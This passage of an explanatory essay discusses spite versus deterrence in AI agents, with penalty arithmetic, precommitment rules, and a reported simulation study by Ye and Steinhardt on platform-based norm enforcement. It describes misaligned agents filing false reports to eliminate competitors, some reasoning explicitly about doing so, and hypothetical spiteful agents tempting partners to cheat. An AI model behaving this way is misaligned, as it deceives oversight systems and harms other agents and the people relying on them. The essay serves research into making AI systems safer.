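An agent can protect itself without spite if it punishes in order to change what others do. Suppose a partner can gain 3 by cheating. The agent catches 75% of cheats but also wrongly accuses 10% of honest partners. With a penalty of F, honesty costs the partner 0.1F on average, and cheating brings in 3 − 0.75F. Honesty is the better choice if

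0.65·F > 3

so any penalty above about 4.6 will deter a partner who thinks ahead. A penalty of 5 costs an honest partner 0.5 per deal. A penalty of 50 would deter cheating too, but would cost an honest partner 5 per deal, and a partner who gained only 4 from an honest deal would stay away.

An agent that values punishment for its own sake has no reason to stop at a penalty of 5. It might even want its partners to cheat, whereas an agent that punishes only to deter would always prefer that nobody cheated. Suppose the agent loses 3 units when it is cheated and enjoys each unit it takes from a cheat as much as 0.2 units of its own. Imposing a penalty of 50 is then worth 10 units to it, which leaves it 7 ahead and gives it a reason to tempt its partners to cheat.

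Vengeful agents have one advantage, which is that others expect them to punish cheating. When two parties meet for the last time, punishing a cheat only leaves the punisher worse off, so an agent that looks only to the future would not do it. A partner who foresees this will cheat. An agent can deter such cheating without wanting the other side to lose, by adopting a rule in advance, such as "refuse any offer below a third", and following it even when doing so no longer benefits the agent. Others must know about the rule and believe the agent will follow it.

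An agent that punishes to deter will sometimes harm both itself and a partner with nothing to gain, as a spiteful agent does. Macé and colleagues think developers must be able to tell the two apart before they can penalise spite safely. Giving agents a choice between two rules that deter equally well may help, since a deterrent agent should choose the milder rule and a vengeful agent the harsher one. Developers would also have to show that removing spite doesn't make their systems much less competitive, or few would remove it.

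### Leaving punishment to a shared system

Agents may not need to punish each other if their platform can do it, but a platform that acts on agents' complaints gives them a new way to do harm. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that marketed products, competed as chatbots or fished from a shared lake. Half the agents were good. The researchers made the other half bad by either prompting them to win at all costs or training them on unrelated bad data, such as harmful medical advice. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first the platform immediately removed every agent that was reported.

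In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents reasoned explicitly about eliminating competitors. In the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain that a marketer benefits from removing any rival, whereas a fishing agent benefits most from removing those who take too many fish. The agents therefore probably filed false reports to win rather than out of spite, since a spiteful agent should have been just as willing to file them in the fishing simulation.

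Ye and Steinhardt then made the system harder to abuse by tracking how reliable each agent's reports had been and penalising repeated false reports more and more heavily. The best version removed half as many good agents as the original while catching bad agents at the same rate, although no version was best in every setting. Escalating penalties allow for honest mistakes and still deter persistent abuse, without requiring any agent to enjoy imposing them.

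### Would less spiteful systems get worse deals?

Macé and colleagues accept that an AI system that shares human values might get worse offers from hostile systems that see it as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because other systems may have too little information about its training to judge how spiteful it is, or may have committed to a bargaining strategy regardless. They also expect work on spite to matter most when other efforts to align a system have failed, in which case people have less reason to mind if that system gets a bad deal. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

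The two-firm market described earlier supports the first of these replies, because spite benefited a firm there only when its rival knew about it. If other systems can't tell how spiteful an agent is, its spite won't win concessions from them, so removing it doesn't weaken the agent's bargaining position.

The reply is weaker if AI systems learn to read each other's motives, from long records of past dealings or by inspecting each other directly. A system known to lack spite could then lose concessions that a spiteful one would have won. But if others can read its motives, it could also show them that it will stick to a rule of refusing unfair offers. That would give it much of the bargaining power that spite provides, and it could choose a rule that does less damage when a threat fails.
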